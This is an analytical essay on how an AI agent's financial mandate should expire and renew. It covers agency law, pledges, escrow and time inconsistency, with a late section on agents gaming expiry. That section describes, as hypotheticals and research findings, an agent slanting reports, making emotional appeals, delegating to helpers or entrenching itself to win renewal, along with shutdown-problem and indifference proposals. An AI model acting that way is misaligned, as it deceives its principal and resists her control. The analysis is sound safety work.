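The agent prepares its final account in December, while it can still look things up. It lists the subscriptions, the standing orders, the trades in progress and any other agents it has passed work to. The accountant compares the list with the bank's own records. As custodian, he can read everything and stop payments, but he has no right to spend Elena's money.

Revocation takes time to spread after the bank cancels the agent's tokens, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes. The bank should therefore accept no new requests after the December payments and check a few days later that nothing else has left the account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that an agent may keep its registration and trusted status with other systems after a revocation, which leaves a dormant risk. The provider has to delete the agent's identity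 from each system and transfer or shut down whatever it controlled. The accountant keeps a copy of the records for the tax office and the heirs.

If Elena returns on 20 July and renews for a year, the new term should still end on 30 June 2032, so that she gains no extra time by renewing late. The agent shouldn't rush to make all the purchases it missed, because prices and her wishes may have changed. If it acted without authority in July, the renewal shouldn't automatically approve what it did. The bank can list any such action on the form and let her accept or reject it.

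Payment alone should never restart the agent. The *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, which Hu and Long designed for agents that outlive their owners, also has descending stages, which it calls an "austerity ladder". As its funds run low, an agent moves from full operation to memorial duties, then to a minimal archive and finally to sealed dormancy. Anyone can revive it by adding funds. This suits an agent meant to last forever, but in Elena's case it would let her provider restart the agent by paying its running costs.

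### Who pays for a deal made after the lapse

Suppose that on 10 July a fault lets the agent order €8,000 of fund units from a broker who has dealt with it for four years. The agent lost the power to buy ten days earlier, but nobody has told the broker. If the agent were human, American agency law would protect the broker. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, an agent who has lost authority can still bind the principal for as long as outsiders reasonably believe the authority continues. If courts treat software the same way, Elena or her estate would have to honour the purchase, and could then try to recover any loss from the provider whose software should have blocked the order.

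This protection is necessary because few people would deal with an agent if they risked losing their money whenever its principal died. But Elena bears the cost, which she may be unable to prevent.

The problem is easier to solve for an end date than for a death, because everyone can know the date in advance. If the agent's credential displays 30 June 2031, a broker who accepts a purchase in July can hardly say he had no warning. He might still wonder whether Elena has renewed, so the bank should also publish the mandate's current status where his software can check it. The uniform LLC act treats outsiders as knowing about a dissolution 90 days after the company files a public statement. Software can look up a record in under a second, so there is little reason to give a broker that long.

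The duty to check should depend on what is at stake. The landlord shouldn't have to consult a register before he accepts €900, and he should be able to keep the money, since her brother lived in the flat that month. The other side should have to check the register before agreeing to a new contract or accepting a payment above a few thousand euros. If the register is down, the deal can wait until the next day.

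The agent's provider and any other agents the provider runs should get no such protection, because they can learn from their own systems that the mandate has lapsed.

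## Protecting long-term commitments from expiry

The research project has more to lose from a lapse than a broker does. A broker can check a register before each deal, but the laboratory running the project has to decide now whether to rely on payments due in the 2040s. If the agent's authority to pay can lapse every year, Elena's pledge is worth less to the laboratory, even if she intends to keep it. This is the most serious objection to renewal requirements, because an end date can weaken a commitment long before the authority expires.

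### A laboratory that needs twenty payments

Suppose Elena pledges €40,000 a year for twenty years to a study of a rare disease. The laboratory must first spend €300,000 of its own money on a cold store for tissue samples, which would be useless for anything else. The study costs €20,000 a year to run, so €20,000 of each payment goes towards the cold store. If all twenty payments arrive, the laboratory gets back €400,000 and can spend the extra €100,000 on other research. (These figures ignore interest.)

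Elena's agent needs a current mandate for each payment. Suppose the mandate has a 5 percent chance each year of lapsing for good, which would end the study. The chance that it survives all twenty years, and that the laboratory receives every payment, is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. On average the laboratory would receive 12.2 payments and recover about €244,000, so it should refuse to build.

| Yearly chance of a lapse | Chance that all twenty payments arrive | Average number of payments | Laboratory's average gain or loss |
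|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20 | +€100,000 |
| 1% | 82% | 18.0 | +€61,000 |
| 5% | 36% | 12.2 | −€56,000 |
| 20% | 1% | 4.0 | −€221,000 |

The laboratory breaks even at a yearly risk of just under 3 percent. The last row uses the term-length model's one-in-five chance of an unwanted lapse. A grace period would reduce the risk that Elena forgets to renew, but it would not help if she died and her niece, who may inherit the unspent money, chose not to renew.

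### How the freedom to stop can cost Elena the study

Elena might seem to lose nothing by staying free to decide later, since she can still pay in year six if that is the right choice. According to Fischer (1988), the case for binding rules in monetary policy had the same weakness until 1977, because an official who was free to choose could always do what a good rule required.

This argument misses that other people act on what they expect an official to do later, as *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explained. A plan that is best at the start may therefore no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, which economists call *time inconsistency*. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, its best response is to pay for dams and levees. People expect this, so they build,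 and the government has to pay. It would have done better with a law against building there.

A simplified version of their model fits Elena's pledge. Let *x* be what the laboratory spends on the cold store, *y* what Elena pays later, and *S*(*x*, *y*) how good the result is in her eyes. In year six the cold store already exists, so she takes *x* as given and chooses the *y* for which:

∂*S*/∂*y* = 0

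At the start, though, the laboratory's spending still depends on what it expects her to pay. The best plan therefore satisfies:

∂*S*/∂*y* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*y*) = 0

The extra term is the benefit Elena gets because a larger expected payment leads the laboratory to build. By year six her payments can no longer affect that decision, so she would choose to pay less than she had planned. The laboratory can work this out in advance and refuse to build. This can happen even if Elena isn't short-sighted and her goals stay the same.

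In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes the value of being able to bind oneself. He notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right is valuable because few people would lend to a corporation they could not sue. Elena needs the same ability to make a promise that others can enforce.

People can also win better terms by binding themselves. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent with instructions that nobody can change in time has the same effect. If the laboratory knows that Elena's agent can offer no more than €40,000, it gains nothing by holding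 out for €45,000. A yearly renewal weakens her position, because the laboratory can ask again each time. But if the laboratory's board has also bound itself, to accept no less than €45,000, the study won't happen because neither side can move.

A pledge that Elena cannot cancel also protects her from pressure. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. The signs give a robber less reason to threaten the driver. Likewise, a relative who knows that Elena cannot cancel the pledge has less reason to press her to cancel it.

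Once the laboratory has built the cold store, it also risks a *hold-up*, in which one side invests and the other then uses the investment to demand better terms. Suppose that after the first payment Elena's niece, acting for her, offers to renew only at €25,000 a year. That still covers the €20,000 a year it costs to run the study, so the laboratory does better to accept than to close. Over the twenty years it recovers €20,000 + 19 × €5,000 = €115,000 of its €300,000. The niece can do this without breaking a promise, because she only has to threaten to let the mandate lapse.

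### Wind farms and an expiring tax credit

American wind power shows how repeated expiry can affect investment. Since the 1990s the United States has offered wind farms a tax credit for the electricity they produce in their first ten years. To qualify, a wind farm originally had to start operating before a deadline, which Congress usually extended by only a year or two. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012), Congress let the credit expire three times between 1999 and 2004 and renewed it retroactively each time. Wiser, Bolinger and Barbose (2007), in *Using the Federal Production Tax Credit to Build a Durable Market*, report that these lapses lasted six, two and nine months.

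The table below combines figures published at the time in *Blowing It*, an article in the trade magazine EC&M, with later industry figures from Wind Systems' *AWEA Report*.

| Year | New wind capacity (megawatts) | Status of the tax credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43 | Renewed in December 1999 after a six-month gap |
| 2001 | about 1,700 | In force |
| 2002 | 410 | Two-month gap |
| 2003 | about 1,700 | In force |
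| 2004 | 480 | Nine-month gap |
| 2012 | 13,131 | In force, due to expire on 31 December |
| 2013 | 1,087 | Extended on 2 January |

In 2013 new wind capacity fell by 92 percent, even though Congress extended the credit almost at once. Factories had already slowed in the months before the deadline. *2013 Wind Technologies Market Report* (Wiser and Bolinger, 2014) records a fall in wind-related jobs from 80,700 to 50,500 in a year.

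The table makes the damage look worse than it was, because developers rushed to finish before each deadline and so had already done some of the following year's work. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Renewable Electricity* (October 2012) cited forecasts that 2013 would bring only 2,000 to 4,000 megawatts of new capacity even with an extension. It also pointed to cheap natural gas, slow growth in electricity demand and state rules on renewable power as other factors. One official forecast suggested that a permanent credit might reduce building in the near term, because developers would not have to hurry.

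Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* explains how uncertainty alone can stop a project. In its example, a wind farm needs 5 cents for each unit of electricity and may receive a credit worth 2 cents. If the credit is certain, the developer can sell the electricity to a utility for 3 cents. If the credit has gone for good, they can agree on 5 cents, provided the electricity is worth that much to the utility. But if nobody knows whether Congress will renew the credit, both sides wait, because the developer's lenders insist on 5 cents and the utility refuses to pay more than 3. If the utility paid more and the credit came back, the developer would keep the difference.

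Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences. Of the 300 who answered the question, 274 expected at least some new projects to go ahead if the credit disappeared forever. Fewer than a tenth of the people contacted replied, and many worked in the industry, but the answers fit the idea that uncertainty caused some of the damage. Wiser and colleagues similarly think that developers probably expected each renewal and waited for it. But the stop-start pattern may have raised the capital cost of wind farms by up to 12 percent.

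The pattern has returned in a different form. Under a recent deadline, developers who started construction before 4 July 2026 have until the end of 2030 to finish. Prado, Gifford and Espinosa report in *US wind growth is becoming a race against the clock* that firm turbine orders in the first quarter of 2026 were more than five times those of a year earlier, while the supply of early-stage projects weakened. The deadline is not the only cause. Utility Dive reports an industry estimate that at least 44,000 megawatts of projects were stuck in military reviews.

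The credit's design also suggests a way to protect Elena's pledge. Once a wind farm was running, investors treated its ten years of credits as secure, whatever Congress decided about later wind farms. Lenders rarely counted on a similar subsidy for publicly owned utilities, because Congress had to fund it every year. Elena's yearly review could cover only whether her agent may make new pledges, without reopening a pledge that a laboratory has already relied on.

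### Longer contracts for investments with one use

Companies seem to take hold-up seriously when they choose the length of their own commitments. A power station built beside a coal mine, with boilers designed for that mine's coal, cannot easily change suppliers, and the mine may have no other customer nearby. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the two sides committed for longer where such investments mattered more.

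The causation could partly run the other way, since a company with a long contract can afford to build more specialised equipment. *Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) addressed this problem by studying how a 1990 change in American clean air law affected coal buying, and also found wide support for the theory. *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) mostly supports the theory, though one of its results went against it.

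For each mandate, Elena can therefore check whether anyone relying on it has spent money they could not recover elsewhere. Nobody has built anything for her investment mandate, so giving it a one-year term does little harm to others. The laboratory, however, will not build its cold store without a commitment of many years.

### The case for letting promises end

A promise that nobody can end also has a drawback. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it during their lives but do not own it forever, and that the dead have no rights over it. He calculated that a generation lasts nineteen years and wanted no debt, law or constitution to run for longer. Elena's pledge would exceed that limit by a year. According to a Coursera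 course on the letter, Madison thought the scheme wildly impractical.

Madison also argued in principle that improvements made by the dead "form a charge against the living who take the ..." (quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*). If Elena's niece inherits Elena's savings, it is likewise reasonable for Elena's debts to come out of them first. Jefferson worried about public debts and laws that bind people who never agreed to them, whereas the pledge only reduces an inheritance. He also did not think heirs had a natural right to inherit. Monticello's *Generational Debt* explains that he believed property returns to society when its owner dies unless society's laws regulate its inheritance.

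A better reason to let promises end is that circumstances change. Suppose the study has a 3 percent chance each year of losing its purpose, perhaps because another team finds a cure. If Elena cannot stop paying, on average about five of her twenty payments, or €105,000, will go to a study that no longer matters. But if her payments stop when the study loses its purpose, the laboratory bears the loss. It would receive 14.75 payments on average, or €295,000, slightly less than it spent.

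A cancellation fee can divide this risk between them. Suppose the contract lets Elena stop at any time if she pays €15,000 for each remaining year. If she stops after the eighth payment, she pays 12 × €15,000 = €180,000 instead of the €480,000 she would still have owed. By then the laboratory has put €160,000 of her payments towards the cold store, so it recovers €340,000 in total. Whenever she stops, it gets back at least its €300,000. The niece's threat also loses its force, because the laboratory can refuse her offer and take the fee.

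### What a contract protects when a mandate lapses

Elena can revoke her agent's mandate whenever she likes, so the laboratory would be unwise to rely on it even if it had no end date. Elena could protect the pledge in several other ways, which work differently if she forgets to renew, dies or wants to stop:

| Arrangement | Elena forgets to renew | Elena dies | Elena or her heirs want to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
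| A contract that binds her estate | She still owes the money | Her estate owes it | They must pay what the contract requires |
| All the money in escrow | Payments continue | Payments continue | They cannot stop payments without a reason the contract allows |
| The laboratory may also renew | The laboratory renews | The agent may lose its authority | They can revoke the mandate |
| One twenty-year mandate | There is nothing to renew | The agent may lose its authority | They can revoke the mandate |
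| An irrevocable right for the laboratory to collect | It collects the money | It collects if the right survives her death | It can still collect |

If Elena signs a contract, she owes the laboratory €40,000 a year whether or not she has an AI agent. If the agent's mandate lapses, her accountant or the executor of her estate can make the payment. Only the agent's discretionary powers expire. These might include judging the laboratory's annual report, agreeing to a later payment date or offering extra money for equipment. Elena can therefore make the renewal requirement as strict as she likes without making the pledge less secure. The laboratory also has a strong incentive to remind her of the debt, so she is unlikely to forget it for long.

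The contract needs careful drafting because many countries enforce a promise to make a gift only if it takes a particular form, such as a notarised deed. Elena should not rely on an informal letter. Her executor may have to hold money back for years, which delays the inheritance. If bad investments or care home fees use up her €2 million, the laboratory may be unable to collect what it is owed, even with a valid claim.

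### Putting money aside

In *escrow*, a neutral third party holds money and releases it on agreed terms. Elena could deposit all €800,000 at the start, or about €654,000 if the deposit earns 2 percent a year and the payments go out at the end of each year. This would protect the laboratory from lapses, her death and the loss of her other savings. But it would take a third of her money, which she might need if she became ill.

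She could instead deposit only the cancellation fee, which would start at €300,000. The escrow holder would return €15,000 to her after each annual payment. The laboratory would still depend on her or her estate to pay for the full study, but if neither had any other money, it could still recover the cost of its cold store from the deposit. She would have to pay the holder's fees and forgo any higher return she could have earned elsewhere, and there is a small risk that the holder fails.

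The escrow holder must also be hard to persuade. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could pay the third party in the bet to release the buyer. He imagines institutions that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, which is a good quality to look for in an escrow company. Elena's contract should let the company depart from the schedule only if the laboratory and Elena (or her estate) both agree. The agent and its provider should have no access to the deposit.

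Paying the laboratory everything at once would create the opposite problem, since it could neglect the study after receiving the money. Schelling recommends dividing a bargain into small steps so that neither side has to trust the other with much at a time. Yearly payments from escrow protect Elena in this way. The laboratory can't protect itself similarly, because it needs the whole cold store from the start and can't build a twentieth of it each year.

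### Sharing the renewal or fixing the term

If the laboratory could also renew the agent's authority to pay, the authority would lapse only if both Elena and the laboratory's director missed the date. Suppose Elena misses it 5 percent of the time and the director 1 percent, independently of each other. The yearly chance of a lapse falls to 0.05 percent, and the pledge has a 99 percent chance of lasting twenty years. If both had to agree to each renewal, that chance would be only 29 percent, lower than with Elena alone.

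The drawback of letting the laboratory renew the agent's authority is that it will always want to. Its power to renew should therefore cover only the fixed €40,000 and none of Elena's other mandates, and the university should confirm each year that the study is still running. Even then, sharing the power to renew protects mainly against a forgotten renewal, because the agent's authority may still end when Elena dies.

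A single twenty-year term would have much the same effect without involving the laboratory. Patents, which Kydland and Prescott discuss, offer a precedent. Once an invention exists, society would benefit if everyone could use it freely, but few people would invest in inventions if governments cancelled patents as soon as the inventions existed. Lawmakers therefore decide in advance how long a patent should last, balancing the reward for inventors against the burden on everyone else.

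A power to pay one fixed sum to one recipient is fairly safe to grant for a long term, and a final date partly addresses the concern behind the rule against perpetuities. But Elena is more likely than not to die before she is 91, so a twenty-year mandate without a contract leaves the laboratory exposed to the most predictable risk, her death. If she prefers some reviews, she could renew the mandate before every fifth payment instead of before every payment. With a 5 percent chance of a lapse each time, the pledge would have an 81 percent chance of surviving the renewals, and the laboratory's expected gain would be about €52,000.

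### Irrevocable authority for someone with a stake

Company law applies the old exception for powers "coupled with an interest" to votes on shares. A *proxy* lets one person vote another's shares, and the owner can normally cancel it. Under FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 212. Voting rights of stockholders*, a proxy that states it is irrevocable is so "only as long as" its holder has a sufficient interest in the shares or the company. A typical example is a lender who has taken the shares as security.

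The courts apply this strictly. An opinion published by Delaware Courts explains that a proxy is more dangerous if the owner cannot revoke it and the holder's interests differ from the owner's. The court therefore requires clear language and reads any ambiguity against the holder. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Determines When A Proxy Is Irrevocable* describes a 2017 case in which the court held that the interest supporting an irrevocable proxy must belong to the holder. *Irrevocable Proxy Too Ambiguous to Enforce* (2022) reports on *Hawkins v. Daniel*, in which the court found that a proxy that did not state it would "run with the shares" was too ambiguous to bind later owners.

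Since Elena's agent has no such interest, it should never hold irrevocable authority. Its provider's fees should not count as an interest, because every provider could then write irrevocability into its standard terms. The laboratory does have an interest, because it has spent €300,000. Elena could give the laboratory an irrevocable right to collect €40,000 a year from a separate account. Her lawyer should make this a security right over the account itself, since a hope of being paid may not be enough. The document should also state that the right binds her heirs.

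If the law followed Delaware's approach, this right would last only as long as the laboratory's stake. After fifteen payments the laboratory would have recovered its €300,000, and the right could become revocable. Until then Elena would have given up a good deal of control. If the laboratory neglected the study, she might have to go to court to stop it from collecting payments, whereas an escrow company could refuse to pay until the university confirmed the facts.

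### How Elena can secure the pledge

Elena should sign a contract that binds her estate and put the €300,000 cancellation fee in escrow. This protects the laboratory if she dies or runs out of money, and still lets her stop by paying a known fee. The contract should replace the yearly approval of changes in the study with conditions both sides agree on at the start. For example, the payments could follow the study if it moves to another university, but could end without a fee if the laboratory chooses to give up the research.

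The agent's mandate to make the payments can then keep its one-year term. Suppose it lapses in 2033 because Elena is in hospital. The agent stops paying, the laboratory sends an invoice, and her accountant pays it under a separate power of attorney. If nobody pays within 60 days, the laboratory can claim the fee from the escrow company. The study can therefore continue after a missed renewal, though a payment may be late.

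Most gifts don't need these precautions. If Elena's agent also sends €50 a month to an animal shelter, the shelter probably hasn't made commitments that depend on the money, so that mandate can lapse.

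## Preventing agents from evading or gaming expiry

Elena's contract protects the laboratory whatever her agent does. Her other mandates are less secure, because the agent writes to her every week, knows when each term ends and can make commitments in her name. It could influence her decision to renew, or arrange for its work to continue after she lets a mandate lapse.

### Why an agent might favour its own renewal

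An agent can favour its own renewal without fearing death, because staying in operation helps it achieve most goals. If its goal is to increase Elena's savings, for example, it can do more for them next year if it is still running. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a formal version of this argument by Turner and colleagues. An agent in a simple virtual world can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room leads to further choices, but shutdown leads to none. For most goals picked at random, the best plan therefore starts with entering one of the rooms.

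Nobody picks an agent's goals at random, though. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these can outweigh the advantage of staying in operation. The argument shows that a motive to continue is common, but not that it will usually outweigh the agent's other goals. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven recent models mostly complied with requests to stop, but none did so in every scenario.

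An agent has less reason to stop when its mandate lapses than when someone asks it to stop. Thorstad compares an AI agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. The request matters to the dog, and to an AI agent it is also evidence that continuing would do harm. But if Elena's mandate lapses because she has died, nobody makes a request, and a loyal agent can only guess what she would have wanted. Her mandate should therefore specify that a missed renewal date is itself her instruction to stop. An agent that respects her wishes then has a clear instruction to follow, even if it suspects that she only forgot to renew.

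### When a loyal agent should ask

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent that wants to help a person, but is unsure what she wants, should let her switch it off. Suppose Elena's agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that another year of trading would be worth €10,000 to her, and a 30 percent chance that it would cost her €15,000. Elena knows which is true. If the agent carries on without asking, the expected benefit to her is:

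0.7 × €10,000 − 0.3 × €15,000 = €2,500

If the agent stops, the benefit is zero. If it asks Elena and obeys her answer, she will refuse in the bad case, so the expected benefit is 0.7 × €10,000 = €7,000. An agent that cares only about Elena's interests will therefore ask, because her power to refuse is worth €4,500.

This result depends on Elena's judgement. If she gives the wrong answer 40 percent of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × €7,000 − 0.4 × €4,500 = €2,400, slightly less than carrying on without her. An agent that noticed her becoming forgetful could then decide to stop consulting her when she most needs protection. After her death, the agent can't ask her and learns nothing about the trades from her silence, so its estimate stays at €2,500 and carrying on still looks better than stopping.

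Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already warned against relying on an agent's uncertainty. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and learn from people's responses, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to fix this kind of game by attaching a shutdown instruction to every choice. The agent's preferences about shutting down should then not depend on its other preferences, so Elena's agent could rate its trades highly and still stop.

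### When renewal earns a reward

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or turn it off. They study a simple case, the *shutdown problem*, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any agents it creates should obey the button too. As long as nobody presses the button, the agent should do its job well. For an expiring mandate, a lapse takes the place of the button press.

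Suppose Elena's provider trains its agents to keep customers. Her agent scores 100 points if she renews and nothing if the mandate lapses. If the agent reports honestly, she has a 60 percent chance of renewing. If it plays down the losing trades, the chance rises to 90 percent, but the agent loses 5 points because its training mildly discourages slanted reports.

- Honest report: 0.6 × 100 = 60 points
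- Slanted report: 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 points

Raising the penalty to 50 points would cut the slanted report's score to 40, but the penalty would still cover only what the provider has defined as slanted. If a touching message about their years together raises the chance of renewal to 80 percent and carries no penalty, it scores 80 and beats the honest report. Soares and colleagues expect this problem with penalties in general, because penalties give the agent a reason to search for kinds of influence that nobody has ruled out. They think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if its makers expect the search to fail.

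The provider also cannot penalise everything that makes Elena more likely to renew, because good work does that too. Thornley (2025) observes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids being shut down by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by satisfying her. This distinction depends on what people want, which makes it hard to train into an agent.

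### What indifference changes

*Indifference* methods leave the agent's influence over renewal in place but remove its motive to use that influence, by making a lapse worth as much to the agent as a renewal. The next table adds an alarming report, which also loses the agent 5 points and cuts the chance of renewal to 20 percent.

| Points if renewed | Points if lapsed | Honest report | Slanted report | Alarming report | Best for the agent |
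|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 85 | 15 | Slanted |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 | Honest |
| 130 | 100 | 118 | 122 | 101 | Slanted |
| 100 | 130 | 112 | 98 | 119 | Alarming |

When the two outcomes are worth the same, the agent only loses points by influencing Elena. The last two rows show how easily this balance is upset. In the third, the agent has found a way to earn more points next year than its provider expected, so it slants the report again. In the fourth, a lapse earns too many points, so the agent tries to get itself dismissed. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise whenever the reward for shutdown is far enough from the right value. They add that an agent with too high a reward for shutdown might deliberately do harm so that people press the shutdown button.

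Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a correction that moves with the agent's expectations. As *Utility indifference* explains, nobody can foresee the best plans an agent will find, so nobody can set the two payoffs equal in advance. Armstrong's method instead adds an amount *θ* to the agent's score after a lapse:

*θ* = best expected score if the mandate continues − best expected score if it lapses

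In the third row, *θ* would be 130 − 100 = 30, which restores the balance.

An indifferent agent still has no reason to protect the renewal system. If the bank's reminder bounces, the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. Nor does it lose anything by passing work to another agent that disregards the end date, which is why Soares and colleagues make the obedience of such agents a separate requirement. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. Indifference is also hard to apply in practice, because today's agents are mostly language models whose goals come from training, and they contain no explicit score to which an engineer could add *θ*.

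### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley starts from the simpler condition that an agent should have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Among futures in which its mandate ends in June 2028, Elena's agent prefers those in which she has more money. The same is true among futures in which the mandate ends in June 2029. The agent has no preference between a future from the first group and one from the second, which for Thornley means that it chooses between them at random.

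This lack of preference differs from a tie between two scores, which a single extra point would break. In Thornley's example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none if the mint came with chocolate chips, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. For Thornley's agent, no improvement is large enough to create a preference between lives of different lengths.

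Thornley proves that such an agent, under some further conditions, acts as if it were certain it could not affect its chance of shutdown. In the example, it would assume a fixed chance of renewal, say 50 percent, whatever it wrote to Elena. If renewal is worth 130 points and a lapse nothing, the honest report scores 65 and the slanted one 60. The slanted report scores 5 points less whatever renewal and a lapse are worth, so nobody has to make the two values match.

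To train an agent this way, developers reduce its reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, in settings where it cannot remember its earlier choices. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues did this with small agents that collect coins on a grid, and that the agents became almost perfectly neutral about how long the game lasted. But a neutral agent can miss out on reward. In one of Thorstad's examples, the agent can press a button to get three more moves, which let it reach more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers.

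For a renewal requirement, much of this limitation is intended, since Elena wants to decide herself whether to extend the agent's work. The remaining, smaller drawback is that the agent would not spend €5 to repair a fault that was about to stop it, so its provider would have to handle such faults.

Success on a grid is also weak evidence that the method would work in a language model that manages €2 million. Neutrality covers only how long the agent itself runs. The agent may still care how Elena's savings do after it stops, which would give it a reason to sign a five-year contract or instruct another agent to carry on. Rules outside the agent have to address such actions.

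### Slanted reports and appeals to stay

Economists have long studied agents who keep information from the people they work for. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but an agent with a badly chosen objective can still mislead its principal. The provider set such an objective by awarding 100 points for a renewal.

Persuasive systems may also be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with chatbots. The training and prompting methods that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. A yearly report from a familiar assistant is a different setting, and Elena might be more trusting or better informed than those participants.

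A review form based on the bank's own records protects her from a slanted annual report, but over the preceding eleven months the agent can still sway her with small remarks about how well the trading is going. The bank's figures also don't show what the agent chose not to do, such as moving her savings to a cheaper fund. An adviser paid by the hour could check for that every few years.

Emotional appeals are a second way to influence her. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In about two in five, the chatbot used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments, these replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment,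 and the tactics made them more likely to want to leave the app for good. One of the six apps used none of the tactics, so they are a design choice.

These effects lasted minutes, whereas Elena has several weeks to complete her form, so the study is weak evidence about yearly renewals. It does show that some companies' products already make their appeals when a user tries to leave.

Attachment can have the same effect when nobody intends it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. Many users protested, some describing the old model as a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Elena might likewise keep a poor investment manager because she enjoys talking to it every morning.

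That could be a good reason to keep the conversations. She should be able to end the trading mandate without losing them, so the bank should put the two under separate mandates. The agent should also not bring up its own renewal, beyond a standard reminder of the date. This rule is hard to enforce in a friendly conversation, because "I've loved helping you this year" may be politeness or an appeal for renewal.

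### Becoming too costly to replace

An agent that has worked for Elena for ten years knows which bills she disputes and which fund she refuses to own. Suppose a new agent would leave her €1,000 a year better off, but switching would cost her €3,000 in fees and effort. Over five years, she would gain €2,000 by switching. If she looks only one year ahead at each renewal, switching seems to lose her €2,000, so she never switches.

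This can happen with any long-serving assistant, but an agent can make it worse by keeping poor records. Elena's mandate should require the agent to record her instructions, contracts and passwords in a form that another provider can use, with the passwords in a vault she controls. Once a year, someone else, such as her accountant, could make a month's payments from those records alone. If the accountant can't work out how to pay the landlord, Elena finds out while the agent can still fix the problem. The rehearsal takes time, however, and some of what the agent has learned about her can't be written down.

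### Surveillance that continued after its law expired

An authority can outlast its end date without anyone breaking a rule, as happened with an American surveillance law in 2026. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. On 11 June the House of Representatives failed to extend it, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). It lapsed the next day, for the first time since it was passed in 2008.

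The surveillance continued after Section 702 ended. A special court had approved the government's procedures under that law for up to a year at a time, in documents called certifications. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders and directives in force on the day of the repeal continue until their own expiry dates. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, so they run until March 2027, about nine months after the law ended. Companies that received directives still have to comply. In 2008, Yahoo refused to obey a directive during a gap between an earlier law and Section 702, and the court ordered it to comply.

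The government can also choose when to ask for approval. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* reports that the government has in the past sought to extend directives before the statute expired, reasoning that they would then outlast it. An approval granted on the law's last day could stay in force for almost a year after the law expires.

There is a good case for some overlap, since it spares the agencies an abrupt stop while Congress argues. The grace period for his rent protects Elena's brother in the same way. But her agent's powers shrink in stages after a lapse, while the agencies can keep using theirs in full until the certifications expire, so the lapse puts less pressure on Congress to decide. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that in late November Congress had still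 not settled whether to restore the law.

Supporters of the law have also tried to choose who renews it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for acting before then because next year's Congress would pass "a very different 702". An agent could similarly ask for renewal when Elena is tired, or wait until her niece is in charge. The bank should therefore fix the renewal period in advance and send the form itself.

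### Helpers and contracts that outlast the term

Suppose Elena's investment mandate ends on 30 June 2028. On 29 June her agent engages a second agent for a year to research funds. Without a further rule, the second agent could keep using her authority until 29 June 2029, much like a surveillance certification that the court approved just before the law expired.

A sub-delegation should therefore never outlast the mandate it comes from, a limit that delegation receipts already enforce. The helper's authority would end on 30 June with the agent's, as would the authority of any agent the helper had engaged. Surapani and colleagues say that in well-designed systems, authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. They add that real arrangements can branch and merge. If the helper also works for Elena's niece, it should lose access to Elena's accounts on 30 June but keep access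 to the niece's, so it too needs a separate credential for each mandate.

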